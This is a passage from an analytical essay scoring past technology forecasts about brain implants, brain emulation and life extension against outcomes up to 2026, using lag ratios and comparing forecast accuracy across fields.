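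*Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes a man with a spinal cord injury who types with a brain implant by attempting 30 different finger movements, three for each finger, which together cover a standard keyboard. A language model helps work out the text. He started at 30 to 40 characters a minute and reached 110, or about 22 words a minute. The decoder's design stayed the same and its accuracy did not improve, so he seems to have got faster through practice, even though he can't move his fingers.

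Speech implants record from the brain areas that control the mouth and throat. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports on a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. In nearly two years at home, he produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute. He rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct. In tests where he tried to say words shown on a screen, the system got more than 99% of them right. Two earlier systems reached 62 and 78 words a minute but got about a quarter of the words wrong, according to the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*.

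Few people have such implants. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, has had more than 30 participants, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Its device has 1,024 electrodes, compared with 256 in the implant used by the man with ALS. About 120 people in China have lived with an implant for more than a month, according to Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum*. Including participants in other trials, the worldwide total is probably a few hundred at most.

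In March 2026, a Chinese device called NEO became the first implant of this kind approved for commercial sale. It helps people with spinal cord injuries move a hand with a powered glove, using only eight electrodes that rest on the membrane around the brain. Surgeons had performed 14 commercial implantations by 5 December.

### Intel's date and BT's list

Popular Science's *Intel Wants Brain Implants in Its Customers' Heads by 2020* (2009) reported that Intel's Pittsburgh laboratory aimed to develop implants that could control many kinds of devices. The trade magazine CIO went further and said Intel's researchers claimed people would not need a keyboard or mouse by 2020. The researchers it quoted were more cautious. One called implants "well within the scope of possibility", and another said people might "eventually" accept them.

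Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, suggested that machines could come to understand human thought directly by 2020. He told the company's developer conference, IDF, that "IDF 2020 seems like a reasonable stop for that", according to ITPro's *Mind reading computers by 2020*. Intel stopped holding the conference in 2017.

| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
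| Intel, as CIO reported it: implants replace keyboard and mouse | 2009 | 2020 | Only patients have implants | Lag ratio at least 1.5 |
| Rattner: machines understand thought directly | 2010 | 2020 | Implants decode attempted movement and speech | At least 1.6 |
| BT: sensory augmentation using implants | 2005 | 2013–2017 | One scientist did it in 2002; no ordinary product followed | No credit for an experiment; at least 2.1 for a product |
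| BT: sensory implants for "direct sensing of cyberspace entities" | 2005 | 2013–2017 | No such product | At least 2.1 |
| BT: thought recognition as everyday input | 2005 | 2016–2020 | Everyday input for a few patients at most | At least 1.6 |
| BT: electronic brain implants | 2005 | 2020s | Doctors already used them for tremor before 2005 | No credit |
| BT: electronic memory enhancement | 2005 | 2020s | Early experiments in patients | Not due |
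| Kurzweil: nanorobots in the brain | 2005 | About 2030 | None in any human brain | Not due |

Intel's forecast would deserve no credit if read more loosely, because Matthew Nagle, a paralysed American, had already used an implant to open email and change television channels by 2006. If "practical" means that a doctor can prescribe the implant, the forecast came true with NEO in 2026, a lag ratio of 1.5, although NEO moves a glove and does not replace a keyboard.

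### Patients and healthy users

Intel and BT expected healthy people to want implants, as did the survey respondents who forecast an implantable phone. So far, the devices have mainly helped patients compensate for abilities they have lost. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* puts normal conversation at 160 words a minute and typing on a phone at 36. A speech implant that produces 56 words a minute is a large gain for someone who can't speak, but a healthy person can already dictate to a phone much faster without surgery.

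NEO may also help patients recover some movement of their own. Yicai Global reports that 81.3% of participants had significantly better arm and hand function a year after surgery, even without external devices. Some of that improvement may come from the training that accompanies the implant.

In memory research, restoration is hard to tell from enhancement. In 2018 American researchers reported that stimulating the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, improved recall by about 35% in a small group of people with epilepsy. The participants already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have restored lost function. BT's word "enhancement" implies that healthy people would benefit, which the result does not show.

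Problems with surgery and materials have caused much of the delay with implants. Electrodes that penetrate the brain displace tissue (Inside BCI, *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface*, 2026), and their signals can fade. In 2024, most of the electrode threads in Neuralink's first patient pulled out of position within weeks. Electrodes on the brain's surface disturb less tissue and may give more stable signals, according to *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*, but they measure the combined activity of many neurons. Neuralink's new patent describes another approach, in which neurons grown outside the body are laid on the brain and grow into it.

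In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that around 2030 billions of nanorobots would travel through the brain's blood vessels and link the brain to computers without surgery. That forecast has a few years left. By comparison, Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 84 million neurons.

### Why a wiring map is not a simulation

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. To make one, researchers preserve a brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Correcting the first complete map of an adult fly's brain took 33 person-years, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026).

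The result is a table whose entries, A_ij, give the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. A simulation also needs values for how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it and how readily each neuron fires, none of which the table includes.

Mineault describes a 2024 fly simulation that used the simplest assumptions to fill in what was unknown. Each pulse from neuron j changed the voltage of neuron i by w × A_ij, with a minus sign if neuron j inhibits others. A neuron fired when its voltage passed a threshold. The researchers gave every neuron the same properties and chose a single value of w for the whole brain by trial and error. Even this crude method can predict some of the circuits involved in feeding and grooming, so the wiring carries a lot of information.

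Biologists published a map of the neural wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but simulations still reproduce only basic behaviour such as crawling, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). It describes an experiment that measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of the worm's neurons. The signals often did not follow the routes that the map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond their synapses.

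| Tissue | Neurons | Map | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 300 | Complete | Crawling and simple responses |
| Fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | Complete | Feeding and grooming circuits, some walking |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | About 120,000 | Partly corrected | Pieces of cortex, with many connections inferred |
| Human, about 1 mm³ of cortex | About 16,000 cells | 104 neurons fully corrected | Brain-sized networks without a real wiring map |

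The fly neuron count comes from *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) calls the map the largest to date. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many as the fly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent fish maps cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, a human map would cost about $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are harder to trace.

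In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulation of 139,255 fly neurons controlling a virtual body that walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) says the simulation can't form memories because it has no rules for changing the connections between neurons.

Realistic movement is also weak evidence that a simulation works like the animal. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) connected a worm's wiring map to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs, because the trained network had learned to produce a fly's movements from a worm's brain.

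### Markram's ten years

Markram led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which began simulating small pieces of rat brain in 2005. At the TEDGlobal conference in July 2009, he predicted a functional artificial brain within ten years, according to New Atlas' *Scientist predicts functional artificial brain in 10 years*. He said that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to speak at the conference. No one has built such a brain, so the lag ratio is at least 1.7.

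Fulfilling the forecast takes more than simulating the right number of neurons. By 2005, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich had already simulated one second of activity in a network of 100 billion simplified neurons, which took 50 days. Blue Brain's most detailed early result, published in 2015, covered about 31,000 rat neurons, or one for every 2.8 million in a human brain. The team used statistical rules to infer most of the connections.

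In 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project for ten years of funding, planned at about €1 billion. Its founders wanted to simulate the whole human brain and to build shared computing tools for neuroscience, medicine and robotics. The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced a detailed brain atlas, a research platform called EBRAINS and models of individual patients' brains, which doctors began testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery. The project ended without a whole-brain simulation, so the lag ratio for that aim is at least 1.3.

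Management disputes partly explain why the Human Brain Project delivered so much less simulation than its founders had promised. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists threatened to boycott the project, complaining that its leaders had narrowed the science and held too much power. A mediator largely agreed with them. The project replaced its leadership in 2015 and gave more weight to shared tools. Even with better management, it would have lacked a map of the human brain's wiring and the measurements needed to turn such a map into a working simulation.

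### A more careful forecast

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) listed the technologies required to copy a human brain, without giving a single date for doing so. It also estimated when a $1 million computer could run the copy, depending on how much biological detail turned out to matter. It estimated that simulating simple spiking neurons would take 10^18 calculations per second, which would be affordable in 2019. Including the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron raised the requirement to 10^22 and moved the date to 2033. Simulating individual molecules moved it to 2111.

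Even the 2019 date was too early. In 2026, at the prices used earlier for Nvidia's GB300, $1 million buys about 9 × 10^16 16-bit calculations per second, about one-eleventh of what is needed. The forecast allowed 11 years and 18 have passed, so the lag ratio is at least 18/11, or 1.6. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, $1 million will buy the required computer in about 2032, and the ratio will be 2.2.

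Price matters less for a well-funded laboratory, which can buy a bigger machine. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million calculations per second. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would need at most about 3 × 10^17 calculations per second, which is within the peak speed of an exascale supercomputer. Memory and the connections between chips would be tighter limits than calculation speed, but they do not explain why much smaller brains are still so hard to simulate.

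The roadmap was right that researchers would have to learn to infer what neurons do from their structure. Zanichelli and colleagues still list this as unsolved. No one has recorded every pulse from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and few datasets combine a wiring map with recordings from the same individual.

More money would probably help, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Worm researchers needed better ways to track neurons in a moving animal and to switch them on with light, and they are now collecting the measurements that the 1986 map lacked. Cheaper chips alone would not have provided those measurements, because a worm simulation fits easily on an ordinary computer.

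## Life extension

No forecast of greatly extended human life that was due by the end of 2026 has come true. The two best-known forecasters in the field, Kurzweil and the British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, expected medicine to reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which remaining life expectancy grows by more than a year each year. Kurzweil has moved his date from 2011 to 2032. De Grey's dates are harder to score because he made them conditional on a level of funding that his programme never received.

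### Three measures that forecasters mix up

Life expectancy at birth in a given year is how long newborns would live on average if that year's death rates at each age never changed. Infant deaths affect it strongly. If a quarter of babies died at birth and everyone else died at 70, life expectancy would be 52.5 years, and saving all the babies would raise it to 70 without any adult living longer. Rich countries have few infant deaths left to prevent, so most further gains have to come from older people living longer.

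Remaining life expectancy is the average number of years left to people who have reached a given age. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, pointed out that this average is more than life expectancy at birth minus a person's age. People who reach 60 have already survived the risks of earlier life, and death rates at each age usually keep falling during their remaining years.

Maximum lifespan is the age of the longest-lived individual. Jeanne Calment of France died in 1997 at 122, and no one else has a verified age of 120 or more.

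The futurist Jim Carroll forecast in 2014 that someone would reach 150 by 2025. Carroll (2025) asked an AI to grade his old forecasts, and it marked this one as a miss. The forecast could not have come true, because the oldest person in 2014 was 116 and could be no more than 127 in 2025. Nobody alive now is older than 117, so nobody can turn 150 before 2059. That is at least 45 years after the forecast instead of 11, a lag ratio of at least 4.1.

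Escape velocity can also be defined precisely in terms of death rates. De Grey noted that the risk of dying rises by about 10% with each year of age at the ages when most people die. If death rates at every age also fall by a fraction *r* each year, a person's risk changes by a factor of about e^(0.1 − *r*) each year. That risk stops rising only when *r* reaches about 10% a year, and death rates must keep falling at that pace for as long as the person lives.

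### De Grey's repair programme

De Grey's plan assumes that normal metabolism damages the body throughout life, but that the damage does little harm until middle age. Doctors would therefore only need to remove enough of the damage from time to time, rather than prevent it. *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (de Grey, 2006) lists seven kinds of damage and a repair for each. The last column of the table gives the progress in people since then.

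| Damage | Proposed repair | Progress in people |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or shrunken cells | Stem cells, growth factors, exercise | Trials of replacement cells, as for diabetes |
| Worn-out cells that harm their neighbours | Treatments that kill them | Small trials |
| Mutations that cause cancer | Removing cells' ability to renew the ends of their chromosomes | Not tried throughout the body |
| Mutations in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy | Backup copies of 13 genes in the cell nucleus | Trials of one gene for an inherited blindness |
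| Waste inside cells | Enzymes from microbes | No known trial |
| Waste between cells | Clearance by the immune system | Approved antibodies for early Alzheimer's disease |
| Links that stiffen tissues | Drugs that break them | One drug reached phase 2 before its maker dropped it |

The Alzheimer's antibodies are the clearest success because they remove the waste they target. But one of them, lecanemab, only slowed patients' decline by about a quarter in its main trial, so removing damage does not necessarily restore what a patient has lost.

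De Grey estimated that halving all seven kinds of damage would give a middle-aged person about 30 more healthy years. Researchers would use those years to improve the treatments, which would add another few decades, and so on. He argued that such refinements are much easier to predict than a first breakthrough. The weak point is that all the repairs must keep pace, because any one kind of damage can be fatal even if the other six are repaired.

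### A mouse by 2014

De Grey expected the first convincing result to come in mice. In 2004 he thought that, with "adequate and focused funding" of perhaps $100 million a year, researchers would very probably be able to take long-lived mice that had already reached two-thirds of their normal lifespan and triple their remaining life within ten years. In a scenario published by IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology, mice treated at age two were living to five instead of three by 2015.

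In 2004 he thought human therapies were probably at least 25 years away and could be 100. In his 2005 conference paper, he put the chance of first-generation therapies within about 25 years at 50%, again subject to funding. In July 2011 he told an interviewer there was a 50% chance of "a decisive level of medical control" over ageing within 25 years or so, according to China Daily (2011). Ten years later he gave the same odds for 15 years, according to SENS Research Foundation's *Defeating Aging by 2036*. His even-odds date therefore moved from about 2030 to about 2036 between 2005 and 2011, and was unchanged in 2021.

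No one has produced the mice that de Grey forecast in 2004. If we ignore his funding condition, the forecast's lag ratio is at least 2.2. But de Grey said in Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on Progress and Timescales in Rejuvenation Research* (2018) that his research foundation had only about $5 million a year. According to MIT Technology Review (2022), the foundation received its largest windfall, $25 million in cryptocurrency, in 2021, around the time its board fired him.

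De Grey estimated in 2018 that the work would go about three times as fast on $50 million a year as on $5 million. If so, ten years of well-funded research would take about thirty on his actual budget, and the mouse result would come in 2034 at the earliest. His forecast is therefore better described as untested than as wrong. But a lack of money can explain only his own programme's lack of results. Altos Labs, a company that works on rejuvenating cells, started in 2022 with $3 billion, and neither it nor anyone else has reported a mouse that meets his target.

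The target has become easier. The 2005 scenario required treatment at 24 months of age to give mice 24 extra months of life. *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation*, from the LEV Foundation, which de Grey now leads, aims for 12 extra months in mice that normally live at least 30 months, with treatment starting at 18 months.

The foundation's first attempt used 1,000 mice and ran from early 2023 to early 2025. De Grey's *The Mouse That Could Change Everything* lists its four treatments: the drug rapamycin, a drug that kills worn-out cells, a gene therapy, and transplants of bone marrow stem cells. According to Live Forever Club's *Rejuvenating Aging*, some of the benefits added together, but the four treatments did not reach the target. A larger study with more treatments was due to begin in 2026 if the foundation could pay for it.

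### Kurzweil's moving date

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that human longevity was growing by almost half a year every year and would grow by more than a year every year "within ten years". In *Reprogramming Biology*, published in Scientific American, he expected it to reach that rate within 15 years. The article describes the final trials of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib as under way, which dates it to 2006. It presents the drug as an example of medicine's new precision, but Pfizer abandoned torcetrapib that December because more patients died with it than without it.

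In *Ray Kurzweil says we’re going to live forever* (2013), Kurzweil again put the date about 15 years away. He put it around 2029 in *the Playboy interview* (Hochman, 2016) and "around 2030" in an extract from his latest book in *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (Kurzweil, 2024). He said roughly 2032 in an October 2025 lecture, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, and still held to that year in July 2026, according to *By 2032, we will defeat aging* (Gefen, 2026).

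| Year of statement | Expected date | Years away | Years the date moved per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2011 | 10 | – |
| 2006 | 2021 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 2013 | 2028 | 15 | 1.0 |
| 2016 | 2029 | 13 | 0.3 |
| 2024 | 2030 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 2025 | 2032 | 7 | 2.0 |

If a forecast date moves one year later every year, the event never gets any closer. Luu noticed that Kurzweil's date moved 18 years later between 2001 and 2016, or 1.2 years per year. Over the whole 24-year series, it moved 21 years, or about 0.9 years per year. Most of the movement came before 2013, and the remaining wait has since halved, so his forecast is now much closer to being tested.

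His claim has also become narrower. In 2001 he described human longevity in general, but in 2024 he expected only "the most diligent and informed people" to reach escape velocity by 2030.

The original date was based partly on a wrong starting figure, that life expectancy around 2001 was rising by almost half a year every year. Luu found that it was rising by 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. If progress doubled every decade, as the forecaster usually assumed, a gain of half a year would grow to a full year by 2011, but a gain of 0.2 years would take until 2024. The doubling assumption was the larger error, because the gains slowed down.

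Only the 2006 and 2013 statements belong to the sample. The 2006 forecast failed, with a lag ratio of at least 1.3, and the 2013 one is not due until 2028. According to a summary of his January 2005 radio appearance on the Coast to Coast AM website (2005), Kurzweil expected a human lifespan of over 100 years by 2019 and around 120 by 2029. If he meant life expectancy at birth, the first part failed, with a lag ratio of at least 1.5, since no country had reached even 90. American life expectancy would have had to grow by an average of 1.6 years per year from 2005, but in 2006 he did not expect growth of even one year per year until about 2021.

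### What happened to life expectancy

| Population | 2005 | 2024 | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in Japan | 85.5 | 87.1 | 0.08 |
| Men in Japan | 78.6 | 81.1 | 0.13 |
| United States | About 77.5 | 79.0 | 0.08 |

A gain of 0.08 years is about one month. A 10% cut in death rates gives everyone roughly the risks of people a year younger, so this gain corresponds to death rates falling by a little under 1% a year, less than a tenth of the rate needed for escape velocity. The remaining life expectancy of Americans aged 65 rose by only about a year in the whole period. Kurzweil nevertheless says that research already gives people back about four months for each year they live, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (2026).

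Even a forecast that assumed no breakthrough and extended the past trend would have been too optimistic. Bostrom (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension*, noted that the highest national life expectancy had risen by three months a year for 150 years. If Japanese women's life expectancy had kept rising at that rate from 2005, it would have reached about 90 by 2024, a gain three times as large as the actual one.

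The COVID-19 pandemic explains part of the shortfall, but the slowdown began earlier. In 2024 the epidemiologist Jay Olshansky and his colleagues published a study in *Nature Aging* of life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in eight of the longest-lived countries, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by an average of 6.5 years over that period, but in most places the gains were shrinking. They concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless researchers find a way to slow ageing itself. This conclusion applies if medicine continues to fight one disease at a time, so it is not evidence that slowing ageing is impossible.

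### Longer-lived mice

The best evidence for the optimists comes from mice, whose lives researchers can now extend with several different treatments.

| Treatment | Age at start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin (2009) | 20 months | Age by which 90% had died rose 14% in females, 9% in males |
| Antibody against the inflammatory protein IL-11 (2024) | 17 months | Median lifespan up 25% in females, 22.5% in males |
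| Rapamycin and the cancer drug trametinib (2025) | 6 months | Median lifespan up 35% in females, 27% in males |
| The hormone oxytocin and a drug that blocks a scarring signal (2025) | 25 months, frail males | Remaining life up 73%, median lifespan up 14% |
| Three reprogramming genes (2024) | 28 months, males | Median remaining life up 109% |

The largest percentage gains are for remaining life in very old animals. In the reprogramming experiment, untreated mice lived about nine more weeks and treated mice about 18, a gain of only 7% in total lifespan. The IL-11 result is more impressive because treatment began in middle age and added roughly seven months, more than half of the 12 months in de Grey's present target.

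These gains may not carry over to people. De Grey himself argued that eating less adds about the same amount of time in every species, six months to a year, so drugs that imitate its effects may do little for humans. Rapamycin, the best-tested drug in the table, is one of these drugs. A 30% gain in mice would mean more than twenty extra years for a person if the percentage carried over, but less than one year if people gained only the same number of months as mice. Also, most laboratory mice die of cancer, so a drug that delays tumours can lengthen their lives without slowing every part of ageing.

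### Reprogramming human cells

In 2006 the biologist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes can turn an adult mouse cell back into a stem cell. Researchers later found that activating three of these genes for a limited time restores some youthful chemical marks on a cell's DNA while the cell keeps functioning. Activating them for too long can make cells lose their identity or form tumours.

In January 2026 the FDA allowed the American company Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial of this method. A harmless virus carries the three genes into the eyes of people with damaged optic nerves, and the genes work only while the patient takes an antibiotic. According to de Grey, David Sinclair, a co-founder of the company, argued in a 2004 radio debate that medicine could extend human life by only about 30%.

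The trial mainly tests safety, and drugs at this stage usually have about an 8% chance of approval. Better eyesight would show that reprogramming can repair one human tissue, but not that it makes people live longer. Contrary Research's *The Anti-Aging Therapeutics Boom* (2026) reports that by June nobody had verifiably tested rejuvenation in humans, and that earlier waves of enthusiasm had ended in disappointing trials.

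### Would a breakthrough show in the statistics?

Optimists reply that national death rates can't show the effect of treatments that nobody has taken yet. Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years* (2024) adds that the effect of new therapies on human lifespan would probably stay unknown for at least ten to twenty years after they arrived. Earlier, when Olshansky joked that everyone who had ever tried to defeat ageing was dead, de Grey answered that all attempts at any difficult technology fail until the first success.

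If the effects take ten to twenty years to appear, flat statistics do not prove that radical life extension will never come. Kurzweil's forecast for 2021 was still wrong, because he expected the extra years to be arriving by then. The same delay would also mean that nobody could confirm in 2032, his current date, that anyone had reached escape velocity.

A test among old people could be quicker, because five or six years would be enough to see a difference. Suppose 10,000 people aged 80 followed the best available programme, and 5% of them died in the first year. If their risk rose by the normal 10% a year, about 590 of the survivors would die in the sixth year. At escape velocity, their risk would stay at 5% or fall, and at most about 390 would die that year.

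The most persuasive result in mice would be 12 extra months of life from treatment begun in middle age, repeated by independent laboratories. Much stronger evidence would be a trial in older people in which treatment reduced deaths from several diseases at once. If combinations of more treatments keep falling short in mice, and death rates in old age continue to decline by only about 1% a year, the forecast dates around 2030 will look steadily less likely.

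Several forecasts from the decade are not yet due. Kurzweil predicted longevity escape velocity in 2028 and a lifespan of 120 in 2029. De Grey gave a 50% chance of success for his forecasts for about 2030 and 2036, so if those dates pass without success, that alone will not show he was wrong.

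## Whether errors follow a pattern across fields

Nearly all forecasts about medicine, the brain and ageing were too hopeful, as were most forecasts about computer hardware. Only solar panels and batteries regularly did better than expected. Across fields, forecasts of a measured quantity came true far more often than forecasts of a first success or of widespread use.

### Eighty-five forecasts by field and kind

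The table covers 85 scored forecasts. A forecast counts as on time if it came true by the last year of its date range, and the on-time column also includes forecasts that were too cautious. The lag ratios for forecasts that are still open are minimums.

| Field | Kind of claim | Forecasts | On time or early | Late | Still open | Disputable | Lag ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, memory, supercomputers | Component | 11 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.3 to 2.1; open 1.4 to 1.6 |
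| | First-instance | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Open 2.1 |
| | Adoption | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Open 2.6 and 4.2 |
| Internet, devices, other digital | First-instance | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Open 1.1 |
| | Adoption | 12 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.3 or 1.4; open 1.1 to 3.7 |
| AI and software | First-instance | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 to 6.7 |
| | Adoption | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Open 1.1 |
| Robots and vehicles | Component | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
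| | First-instance | 9 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.2 to 2.1; open 1.9 to 5.5 |
| | Adoption | 7 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | About 1.0; open 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Solar panels and batteries | Component | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Four below 1, one of 1.2 |
| | Adoption | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Below 1 |
| Biotechnology and medicine | Component | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4; open 1.1 |
| | First-instance | 10 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1.0 and 2.5; open 1.1 to 4.2 |
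| | Adoption | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Open 2.6 |
| Brain technology | First-instance | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Open 1.3 to 2.1 |
| | Adoption | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Open 1.5 and 1.6 |
| Life extension | First-instance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Open 4.1 |
| | Adoption | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Open 1.3 and 1.5 |

In total, 15 forecasts came true on time or early, 12 came true late, 45 are still open and 13 are disputable. The table leaves out de Grey's forecasts, which depended on funding he never received, and BT entries that had already come true by 2005. It includes all 21 items from the World Economic Forum's survey. Forecasts of life expectancy count as adoption forecasts, because a national average rises quickly only if a treatment reaches many people. A few other forecasts could also go in a different row.

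Many cells hold only one or two forecasts, and 53 of the 85 come from two lists, BT's and the World Economic Forum's. Forecasts from the same list often fail together, so the totals are weaker evidence than they look.

The sample also makes forecasters look more optimistic than they were, because it excludes forecasts due after 2026. Some of those have already come true, so they underestimated progress. They include the International Energy Agency's forecast of 3,000 gigawatts of solar panels by 2050, the AGI-09 participants' 2030 date for an AI that could pass a nine-year-old's exam and, on a generous reading, Watson's forecast that a weight-loss drug was fifty years away. Other forecasts for those later years will fail, but nobody can yet count them.

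### Too cautious about hardware, too hopeful about biology

Of the 22 forecasts about medicine, the brain and life extension, 20 were too optimistic, as were 10 of the 15 about chips, memory and supercomputers. Six of the seven forecasts about solar panels and batteries were too cautious. The popular idea that forecasters overestimate progress in medicine and underestimate it in hardware is therefore right about medicine, but it holds for hardware only if "hardware" means solar panels and batteries.

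The belief that people underestimate electronics may come from an earlier period. The economist John Kay looked back at a famous set of forecasts from 1967 and argued that anyone who had extended the trends of the time would have greatly overestimated progress in new materials, transport and drugs, and underestimated it only in electronics. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* also accepts that technology forecasts are usually too optimistic, but gives computers and wireless telephones as exceptions. Moore's law was only two years old in 1967, but by 2005 forecasters knew it well, and both Kurzweil and the chip industry expected faster progress than actually followed.

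Experts have sometimes been too cautious about biology as well. Every five years or so since 1971, the Japanese government has run a Delphi survey, which asks experts the same questions in rounds and shows them the group's answers in between. In a survey published in 1997, experts expected cloning livestock from ordinary body cells to become possible in 2015. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, notes that they answered just before Dolly, the cloned sheep, was announced in February 1997.

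The dates forecast for other medical advances in the Japanese surveys also kept getting later. In 1977 the experts expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993. In the 1992 survey the forecast was 2007 or 2011, depending on the panel, and in the survey completed in 2010 it was 2023 for the development of a suitable drug. The date moved 30 years later over about 33 years, or 0.9 years per year, the same rate as Kurzweil's date for longevity escape velocity.

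### Did software do better?

One reader who graded Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts in 2020 noticed a different pattern. Kurzweil had expected too much of hardware and biology, but his software forecasts were much better. Several of them, including those about live captions and translation apps, had come true only recently.

The sample partly supports this. By the end of 2026, five of the eight forecasts about AI and software had come true, compared with six of the 15 about computer hardware and three of the 22 about medicine, the brain and ageing. Only one of those five AI and software forecasts, the portable translator, came true on time. The other four had lag ratios of about 2 to 7, so forecasts in this field were better at predicting whether something would happen, but not when.

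Those four also came true because of the same recent advance in language models, so they are closer to one success than to four.

### Does the kind of claim matter more?

Adding up the fields gives a clearer difference.

| Kind of claim | Forecasts | On time or early | True by the end of 2026 | Disputable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 19 | 9 (47%) | 13 (68%) | 0 |
| First-instance | 36 | 2 (6%) | 9 (25%) | 10 |
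| Adoption | 30 | 4 (13%) | 5 (17%) | 3 |

However, 16 of the 19 component forecasts are about computer hardware, solar panels or batteries, so their success could be due to those fields rather than to the kind of forecast. Excluding solar panels and batteries narrows the gap but does not close it. Of the remaining forecasts, 5 of 14 component forecasts were on time (36%), compared with 4 of 64 others (6%). Moving the two life expectancy forecasts into the component group would lower the 36% to 31%.

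BT's list allows a fairer comparison, because the same two editors wrote every entry in the same year. Three of their five component forecasts were on time, compared with two of 18 first-instance forecasts and two of nine adoption forecasts. If the kind of claim made no difference, component forecasts would do at least this well about 6% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

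Medicine fits the same pattern, since forecasts about its tools did better than those about its treatments. Its forecasting record looks worse than computing's partly because people made more forecasts about treatments than about tools.

Field still matters, though. Both adoption forecasts for solar power were too cautious, while only two of the other 28 adoption forecasts came true on time. Neither first-instance nor adoption forecasts were clearly more accurate. Adoption forecasts did slightly better on a strict count, but first-instance forecasts did better if all the disputable ones count as successes, with 12 of 36 succeeding against 7 of 30.

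### What larger studies found

Several larger studies compare fields, although most of the forecasts they cover predate 2005. The best known, Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), assessed the 1967 forecasts that Kay discussed. These came from *The Year 2000*, in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of eight other fields.

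According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts rated each of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. Business use of computers was among the best rated and human hibernation among the worst. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts, so about half as many came true as they seem to have expected, and the World Economic Forum's respondents did no better.

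Forecasts of military technology show a similar gap between fields. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 forecasts for 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten US Army scientists to grade them for accuracy from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyberwarfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if half-true forecasts count as true, and 3.5% of the time if they don't.

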